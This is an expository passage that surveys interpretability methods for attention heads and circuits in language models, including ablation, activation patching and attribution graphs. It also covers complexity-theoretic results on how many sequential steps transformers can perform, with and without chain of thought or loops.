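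The result of removing a head's output depends on what replaces it. Setting the output to zero is simple, but later layers may rely on its usual average, so zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Any damage may then come from that state rather than from the lost information. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeros and instead used mean ablation, replacing each output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes the information about which name it is.

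*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy programming mistake when removing a single head. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, and the output matrix then mixes the numbers from all 12 heads in a layer into a vector of 768. Zeroing 64 entries of that vector removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Counting correct answers can also hide an effect, because the probability of the correct answer could fall from 0.99 to 0.60 and it would still be the top answer. And if a researcher tries 144 heads and reports the one with the largest effect, that effect may be partly due to chance. Comparing that head with similar ones, on prompts that weren't used to choose it, addresses this problem.

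A small effect from removing a head is ambiguous too, because other components may compensate. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's lead, but removing it lowers the lead by only 0.2. Later components have repaired the other 0.3, by the measure in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out a whole attention layer during factual recall made another layer's effect increase. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to alter fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the rest, which supports the idea that other heads had been compensating.

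### Patching in a state from another input

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it produced on a different prompt. For indirect object identification, the clean prompt could end "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", and the corrupted prompt could end "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, inserts one head's output from the clean run, and measures how much the model's prediction shifts back toward "Mary".

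Suppose the logit of "Mary" leads that of "John" by 4 on the clean prompt and trails it by 2 on the corrupted prompt. If the patch restores a lead of 2.5, the share of the effect that it recovers is

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

A patch that changes nothing scores 0 per cent, and one that fully restores the clean lead scores 100 per cent. The heads' scores need not add up to 100 per cent, because heads can duplicate or depend on one another.

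*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that inserting clean states into the corrupted run tests which states are sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting corrupted states into the clean run tests which are necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can supply "Mary" alone, restoring one fixes the corrupted run, but corrupting one doesn't change the clean run's answer. If the answer needs both heads, restoring one doesn't fix the corrupted run, but corrupting one breaks the clean run. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both heads in one of these cases.

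Patching can only reveal a head's role in processing what differs between the two prompts. Heads that detect that a name should come next do the same thing in both, so patching them has no effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that how the prompt is corrupted and how the effect is measured can change which components look important. It recommends corrupting a prompt by swapping in comparable tokens, because some other corruptions may put the model into unnatural states.

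An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the head, including other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what the head sends along a chosen route, such as directly to the logits or to the queries of one later head. Of these tests, it gives the most specific evidence but takes the most work, because a model has far more routes than heads.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

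Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the answer backwards through GPT-2 small. The model prefers the right name over the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. They first found three heads that directly affect this lead, which they called name movers. These heads give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average. When their output is converted into token scores, the name they attend to ranks among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

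The next step was to find which heads determine the name movers' queries, and then which heads provide input to those heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | A record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | A signal that the name is repeated |
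| Induction | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | The same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | A change to the name movers' queries that steers them away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Mostly "Mary" | A lower logit for the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Little, until the name movers are gone |

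Together, the heads find the repeated name, exclude it and output the other one. The repeated name counts as an intermediate result under the three conditions for reasoning, and altering the signal about it changes the model's preference. The procedure has only a few steps and is spread across a chain of heads, so no single head identifies the indirect object. The model also relies on its MLP layers. It could do the task without any one of them except the first, but not if all the later ones were removed together.

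When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87 per cent of its lead. They also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model excludes repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, whereas with an extra mention of "John" instead, it was 0.4 per cent.

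The circuit failed a stricter test of completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model reduce their performance equally. Removing randomly chosen heads had similar effects on both, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left their leads 3.09 apart, almost as much as the full model's original lead. The backup heads show how such gaps can arise. Removing all three name movers reduced the model's lead by only 5 per cent, because heads that normally contribute little took over. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test the idea.

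Later work confirmed the core of the circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found the same three name movers and two negative name movers by a different method. But several of the original descriptions turned out to be incomplete or too narrow:

- Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit relies on a signal about the position of the first "John", without working out what it encoded. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that it mostly records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Taking the signal from prompts with different names and extra filler text preserved 93 per cent of the lead, as long as the name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent.
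- One of the negative name movers has a more general job. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), it lowers the score of a token that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, whether or not the token is a name. This accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text.
- *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found 21 more heads in GPT-2 small whose weights can copy names, six of them known backups. The name movers' weights also implement many other relations.
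- The mechanism depends on the order of the names. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that when the right answer is the second name, one name mover relies on a signal meaning roughly "second item in a pair". When it is the first name, the same head receives more general cues about sentence structure. Averaging over both kinds of prompt hides the difference.

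*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used mean ablation to find the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in each of three models, which have 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It then confirmed in the unmodified models that each head attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes, because a circuit that answers correctly where the model fails does not fully describe the model. The model made 640 mistakes in 60,000 prompts.

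### Feature circuits and their blind spot

Attention heads are hard to study individually because most do several jobs. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90 per cent perform at least two unrelated tasks. One head, for example, both copies digits and completes web addresses. Many researchers therefore study features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's internal vectors that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

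In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues connect features into attribution graphs. They train a substitute for the model's MLP layers that approximates the layers' output using millions of features, only about a hundred of which are active at each token. The graph for a prompt links the input tokens to the active features and the features to the output. Each link's weight is the source's activity multiplied by a connection strength, so a feature with activity 3 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.5 to its target. They remove the weakest links, then test the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model. Researchers have used this method to study two-hop questions and how models plan rhymes.

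Training the substitute takes a lot of compute, and even the largest version for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts selected to exclude easy predictions. For each prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but these appear in the graph as unexplained errors. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the model could answer only because a feature was inactive.

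The most serious gap is that the graph shows what information each attention head moved but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues hold every attention weight at the value it had on that prompt so that the links' contributions can be summed. The graph therefore omits how the model matched "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally prompt and how it selected the correct option in the multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

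### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath and colleagues addressed this gap by breaking down the attention score itself. Since a score is the dot product of a query and a key, and each of these comes from a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ Bᵢⱼ + remainder

Here qᵢ is the activity of feature i at the position that attends, kⱼ is the activity of feature j at the position it might attend to, and Bᵢⱼ comes from the head's query and key matrices. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. The team also calculated how much of each link in an attribution graph passes through each head.

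The researchers applied this method to a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. In a head of the first kind, if the "yellow" feature has activity 2, the "banana" feature has activity 3, and B is 0.5 for this pair, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. If B is −0.5 for "red" and "banana", an equally active "red" feature subtracts 3. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

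Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The heads appear to carry out the check by matching query and key, so they do more than fetch a result that other layers have computed. They still depend on earlier layers for the features they compare.

The method explains a token's attention score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 3 gets 95 per cent of the weight if the only other token scores 0, but less than 1 per cent if the other token scores 8. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the competing tokens by hand but had no automatic way to identify the important ones.

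To account for the competition between tokens for a head's attention, Franco and colleagues divide the head's inputs into small signals from earlier components and remove the most influential ones until the final attention weight falls below a threshold. This requires one forward pass of the model and no corrupted prompts or substitute model. But the method does not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal. Automatically generated descriptions of the signals passed a statistical test in only 63 per cent of cases for GPT-2 small and 31 per cent for the larger Gemma-2 2B.

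*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares query-key pairs that share a property with pairs that do not, and uses the difference to isolate the part of the vectors responsible for the match. The researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. Swapping the category part of the keys between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. Researchers must choose which property to look for, so the method can miss properties they did not think of.

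All these methods start from particular prompts, which can mislead about what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head's behaviour across ordinary text. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to help measure the width of a line. It also connects the two parts of long words that the tokeniser has split, and the two parts of years such as 1776. Its feature interactions suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but direct tests showed strong attention only up to 1986.

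By contrast, the head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions responded most strongly to texts that were not multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant, but Luger and colleagues have not yet described this behaviour precisely enough to test the description across the data.

HeadVis also shows why the attended word can be a poor guide to the information a head uses. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The same head was also tested on 185 artificial sentences, each listing four cities from a country and one foreign city. In 98 per cent of them, it attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.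 The pattern was much harder to recognise in ordinary text.

HeadVis examines one pair of positions at a time, so it can miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". A single behaviour may also be spread across several heads. *Progress on Attention* reports preliminary evidence for this. When each attention feature was restricted to one head, it usually took two to four times as many active features to imitate a layer equally well. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed example of a behaviour spread across heads in a real language model. If such behaviours exist, tests of individual heads could miss them.

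## How many dependent steps fit in one pass

Mathematical proofs can settle some claims about a forward pass without experiments. These proofs come from computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of its input. For a transformer, the main resource is the number of layers, which stays the same however long the text is, so a longer problem may need more dependent steps than the layers can perform.

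### A fixed number of parallel stages

Complexity theorists model this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. The gates in a stage all work at once, and each can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, for example as its square or cube. Checking whether most of a million bits are 1 takes one stage, because a single majority gate can take them all as inputs.

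A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain why in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, by replacing each operation in the model with a small circuit. Multiplying two numbers takes a fixed number of stages, and so does averaging the values from n positions, although averaging requires majority gates. If one layer takes c stages, 32 layers take 32c, and neither number depends on the length of the text. The limit comes from the fixed number of layers, so it would apply even if the MLP layers did most of the computation.

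The argument assumes that the numbers inside the model have roughly log₂ n bits for a text of n tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer is weaker still. It can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text, so it can't solve even the majority problem at every length. Numbers of unlimited precision could make a transformer much more powerful, but no real computer has them.

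### Problems beyond the limit

Graph connectivity is the standard example of a problem that seems to need more dependent steps than fit in one pass. The input is a list of links between points, such as who knows whom, and the question is whether a chain of links joins two given points. If TC0 circuits could solve this, they could also solve every problem that a program can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists believe TC0 circuits can't do that, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve connectivity in one pass for graphs of every size.

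Other problems depend on similar assumptions:

| Problem | A fixed number of layers is enough only if TC0 contains | Is a number of layers that grows with log n enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles | Every problem that circuits of two-input gates can solve in about log n stages (NC1) | Yes |
| Graph connectivity | Every problem that a program can solve with about log n bits of memory (L) | Yes |
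| Computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit | Every problem that a program can solve in polynomial time (P) | Only if polynomially many processors can solve every problem in P in a small number of parallel stages (NC = P) |

In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. A claim that a transformer "cannot" solve connectivity in one pass should therefore name the unproven assumption it depends on.

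### Following eight pointers in three layers

A fixed number of layers does not limit a model to one step per layer. Suppose each position in a text stores the number of an earlier position, forming the chain 20 → 17 → 15 → 12 → 9 → 7 → 4 → 3 → 1. Position 1 points to itself. The task is to find where eight steps from position 20 lead. Three layers are enough if every position doubles the length of its jump at each layer:

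| Position | Pointer at the start (1 step) | After layer 1 (2 steps) | After layer 2 (4 steps) | After layer 3 (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| 17 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

One attention head per layer can do this. The query at each position encodes the pointer stored there, each key encodes its position's own number, and each value carries its position's pointer. In the first layer, position 20 gives nearly all its attention weight to position 17 and copies the pointer 15, while position 15 copies the pointer 9 from position 12. In the second layer, position 20 reads position 15 and gets 9, and in the third it reads position 9 and gets 1. Ten layers would cover 1,024 steps.

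Doubling works because position 15 can compute where its jumps lead before position 20 reads it. More generally, doubling requires that two steps combine into one longer step of the same kind. Nobody knows how to do this for every problem, which is why the last row of the table of problems has an "only if".

Doubling also makes intermediate results harder to find inside a model. Position 20 holds 17, 15, 9 and 1 in turn, but never 12, 7, 4 or 3. A researcher who probed that position for every link in the chain would find only half of them, and might wrongly conclude that the model had recalled the answer instead of computing it.

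The example starts with the pointers already in place, whereas a model reading text has to construct them. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that repeats the induction head's rule several times. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a", and the most recent earlier "a" comes before a "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The nearest "b" before it precedes a "c", so two hops lead to "c". They proved that a transformer with one head per layer can make k hops with

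layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives two layers for one hop, as in the induction circuit, and five layers for eight hops.

Sanford and colleagues also trained small models on strings of 100 letters. Four-layer models learned up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the proof, which suggests that the models had learned a similar method. A proof that the number of layers must grow with log k depends on another conjecture. This conjecture concerns how many rounds of messages a group of computers with small memories needs to distinguish one large ring of points from two rings of half the size.

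Recurrent networks cannot use this shortcut efficiently. Sanford and colleagues proved, without relying on that conjecture, that a recurrent network needs either at least k layers for k hops or an internal state that grows in proportion to the length of the text. The result covers Mamba, a recent recurrent design, and they proved similar limits for some approximations of attention that need less computation. Following many chains in parallel is thus a computational advantage of full attention that not all deep networks share.

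### Layers that grow with the logarithm of the input

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can solve graph connectivity if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Their construction records which pairs of points have a path between them of at most 1 link, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Two points have a path of at most 8 links if some midpoint lies within 4 links of both. One layer looks up the two halves of the path for every possible midpoint, and the next checks whether any midpoint works. Each doubling therefore takes two layers, and the setup and final answer take 18 more:

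layers = 18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉

Here n is the number of points and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, a model with 32 layers could handle 128 points, and one with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Some of its heads also read the whole input without a causal mask, which the usual text-generating models do not allow. The figures show how quickly the number of points grows with depth in this construction, but they don't describe what Llama or any other existing model can do.

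The same paper covers regular languages, which are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading its input once. Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles is a hard example. Merrill and Sabharwal's most economical construction takes 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n tokens, so 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.)

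Merrill and Sabharwal then trained models with 6 to 24 layers on the shuffling task and measured how many shuffles each could track with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the construction. By their fitted formula, six layers are enough for about 23 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310. Width helped much less. By their fit, doubling the width of a six-layer model from 512 to 1,024 raises the number from about 23 to about 30. This agrees with their proof that a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

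### Written steps as extra depth

A model can also get more sequential steps by writing a chain of thought and reading it back. How much this adds depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length n of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results, which differ somewhat in their assumptions about attention and precision:

| Number of written tokens | What the transformer can compute |
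|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can compute |

*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) explains the surprising result in the second row. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model uses ten extra passes to write ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. It could write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts. A circuit can check all of them at once and select the one the model would have written, so it can do the work of the ten passes in a fixed number of stages.

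This argument is less relevant to real models than it looks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts is about n to the power of 15.6. That is polynomial, but the circuit would be far larger than any model anyone could build. Ten written tokens may therefore help a real model a great deal, even though they do not move transformers into a larger complexity class.

A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. It could solve connectivity by exploring the graph outwards from the starting point and writing down each point it reaches. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) argues that many short chains do not replace one long one. In its version of the problem, a graph has two separate parts, and the model must work out which of two points lies in the same part as a third. The paper proves that, if TC0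 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss on large problems. Counting the votes adds only a few stages to a circuit that has a fixed number, so the total is still fixed.

For a more precise comparison, Mirtaheri and colleagues treated each written step as a lookup of one point's neighbours. If the graph consists of two separate paths of 100 links each, 99 lookups are always enough. With 49 or fewer, the accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, so voting cannot improve it. Real models can do more in one step than look up one point's neighbours, but in experiments on related graphs, slightly shortening the chain could still require many more attempts to reach the same accuracy. This was true of both a small model trained on the task and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

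### Written steps compared with loops

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before producing an output, which adds depth without adding parameters. This is a form of latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay in the model's internal vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity construction repeats one pair of layers about log₂ n times. About log n loops are therefore enough to solve connectivity, whereas about log n written tokens are not, unless TC0 is larger than complexity theorists believe.

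Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, explain the difference by comparing the size of a computation with its depth. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions (the size), but only six rounds (the depth) if 32 pairs are added at once, then 16 pairs, and so on. A chain of thought carries out the additions one at a time, so its length grows with their number. A loop can update every position at once, so a wide enough model can do all the additions in a round together.

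Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The table shows their accuracy in per cent:

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of 64 group elements | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Connectivity in graphs of size 32 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Finding the edit distance between two strings | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

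Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps favours loops, because each loop recomputes the vectors at every position, while a written step computes only one new position. Xu and Sato defend the comparison by arguing that the two take a similar time on modern hardware, which can process all the positions in parallel.

Written steps have an advantage over loops when randomness helps. Each written token is usually chosen at random, so a chain of thought can run random trials and average the results, which is a good way to estimate quantities such as the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula. A loop makes no random choices between iterations. Xu and Sato proved that chains of thought can approximate some counts that loops cannot, if some counting problems have efficient random approximations but no efficient deterministic ones.

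Loops also differ in how much information they carry from one iteration to the next. Xu and Sato's looped models keep a vector for every position in the input, but *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) considers loops that pass on only a few vectors. Eight vectors of 512 numbers, at 16 bits per number, hold 65,536 bits however many times the loop runs. Each written token from a vocabulary of 50,000 adds almost 16 bits that later steps can read, so a chain of thought holds more than this loop after about 4,200 tokens. Zhang proved that loops with such small memories cannot solve the hardest polynomial-time problems, even with polynomially many iterations. The proof assumes that some polynomial-time problems require more memory than any fixed power of log n, where n is the length of the input.

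A model can also combine the two methods. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a transformer that loops L times before writing each token, so each token covers L steps of a simulated computation. The result is purely theoretical and assumes the input is already arranged in the model's internal memory. It still gives a reason not to measure a model's sequential steps by the length of its chain of thought, especially if the model has loops.

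### What "attention is Turing-complete" means

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, moving at most one cell at a time. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory. In *Attention is Turing-Complete*, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) proved that transformers with hard attention, where only the highest-scoring positions get any weight, are Turing-complete.

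The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (2024), by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, mark the statement "Transformers are Turing-complete" as "too informal". Their fuller version specifies a transformer decoder with hard attention, position embeddings and intermediate steps. The intermediate steps are essential because a program may run for longer than any single pass. The theorem therefore applies to a whole transformer reading its own output, not to an attention head or a single forward pass.

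In the usual kind of proof, the transformer writes a token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer does not store the tape itself, so it has to reconstruct the symbol in the current cell. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. Attention adds up the moves to find that the machine is now at cell 1. It then finds the previous time the machine was at cell 1, which was after the first move, and retrieves the symbol that the machine wrote there. In Zhou and Lu's related construction, the MLP layers then apply the machine's rules, so attention retrieves the information but does not carry out the program alone.

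The early proofs also assumed numbers of growing or unlimited precision, since the model must distinguish cell 1,000,000 from cell 1,000,001. And they assumed an unlimited context, whereas real models can process only a fixed maximum number of tokens. No real model is Turing-complete in the strict sense, but neither is a laptop, since its memory is limited.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that ordinary transformers, which use softmax attention, are Turing-complete. The proof relies on softmax attention's ability to count. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 12 tokens and three of them are "a", those three get a quarter of the weight in total. This is enough to simulate a machine that stores numbers in counters instead of symbols on a tape. For some tasks, such as recognising palindromes, the construction also needs information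 about the distance between tokens.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) report that the number of tokens written in Jiang and colleagues' construction grows exponentially with the running time of the simulated machine. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction avoids this slowdown and works with softmax attention and the 16-bit numbers common in practice, for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Turing completeness therefore depends much less on unrealistic arithmetic than it did in 2021, but the model's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the context length, so each maximum length needs a different model.

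### From theorems to trained models

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealised learning procedure would find weights that also work on longer inputs, but ordinary training does not use that procedure. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that transformers are hard to train on some of the regular-language tasks their own theorem covers.

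Brösamle and Eckstein also tested whether their theorem predicts anything about training. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a search procedure that tries a number and goes back when it fails. Models that regularly replaced their written steps with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size without summaries failed once the text grew beyond a certain length. Making the model larger helped, as the theorem suggested. Increasing numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits, which earlier theory suggested, made almost no difference. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and the models had complete examples of the search procedure to learn from.

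Most limits on how many dependent steps fit in one pass apply to a model that must be right on every input, so a model could answer 95 per cent of connectivity questions correctly without contradicting those limits. Such a score is weak evidence of long sequential computation, because the paths may be short or the model may use a shortcut such as counting the links.

The TC0 limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length. For inputs up to any fixed length, a large enough circuit could store all the answers, so the theorem can't be used to predict the length at which a particular model will fail. If TC0 does not contain L, the theorem implies that no model with a fixed number of layers can solve connectivity for graphs of every size in one pass. It does not imply that a model with 32 layers can follow at most 32 links, and pointer doubling shows that this is false as a general rule. Nor does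 it prevent a model with dozens of layers from answering a two-hop question in one pass. If a model gets "Which currency does Beethoven's native country use?" wrong, the explanation must lie in what the model learned and where in its layers it learned it.

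## Following a short chain of facts inside one pass

The simplest test of latent reasoning is a two-hop question, such as "What is the currency of Beethoven's native country?", that a model must answer without writing any steps. Researchers call the middle link, here Germany, the bridge entity. They first ask about each fact separately, because a model that does not know Germany's currency will fail whether or not it can combine facts. They then replace the bridge entity inside the network and check whether the answer changes to match.

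### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made this replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They started with an attribution graph. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital features together raise the score of "Austin".

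The researchers then tested the graph by changing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most direct test, they took the California features from a run of the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and substituted them for the Texas features in a run of the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

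The model therefore computed an intermediate result that affected its answer. The example is weaker evidence that the procedure works on new cases, because a lot of text mentions Dallas and Austin together. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined the two-step route with plain recall.

Attention and MLP layers both contribute to this chain. Only attention can bring information about Dallas to the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. MLP layers seem to perform the step from Dallas to Texas, and other research also links them to retrieving facts. But this split is partly a result of the method, which breaks only the MLP layers into features. If an attention head helped to turn "Texas" into "Austin", as some of Haiku's heads turn "small" into "large", the graph would show only a link between two features.

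Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* measures this fraction for two circuits that answer questions about capitals. The features selected for the explanation had an average replacement score of 0.53, meaning roughly half of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through them.

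### Second hops that come too late

Much of the earlier research looked at why models fail two-hop questions even when they have both facts stored. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, which found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. Many failures occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late.

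An intermediate result can come too late to be useful because the layers run once, in a fixed order. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores facts about national currencies in layers 10 to 18. Those layers can supply "euro" if the model has reached "Germany" by layer 8, but not if "Germany" first appears at layer 20, because they have already run.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching, which copies an internal vector from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the layers in between. In the example, copying the vector from layer 20 into layer 8 would let layers 10 to 18 process "Germany". Back-patching corrected many wrong answers, which implies that the model had the facts it needed but retrieved them in an unhelpful order. The method is better for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because someone has to find a pair of layers that gives the right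 answer.

Other failures have different causes. Pan and colleagues report that Llama 2 models often recalled the bridge entity reliably but then did not apply the second fact to it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that higher layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has retrieved correctly. In a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, the signal for the bridge entity was sometimes so strong that it outweighed the answer, as if the model replied "Germany" when asked for the currency. Accuracy improved substantially when they added "back-attention", which lets lower layers read higher-layer vectors from other positions. Ordinary attention cannot do this.

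### Learning to combine facts

Small models can learn to combine facts, but this may take far longer than learning the facts. Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts and some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of those facts. According to Pan and colleagues, the models first memorised the training examples and learned to combine facts only after much more training, a delayed improvement known as grokking. A circuit that computed the conclusions gradually replaced the one that had memorised them.

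This happened sooner when the training data contained more conclusions per basic fact. When there are enough conclusions to learn, memorising each one is less efficient than learning the rule that produces them. Pan and colleagues cite later work suggesting that ordinary text often contains too few conclusions to trigger the change, but that adding artificial ones can help.

Longer chains are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Teaching short chains first reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

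The linear growth in layers contrasts with pointer doubling, which needs each link to have its own position in the text. A fact stored in the weights has no such position, so the model probably cannot prepare the later part of the chain in advance.

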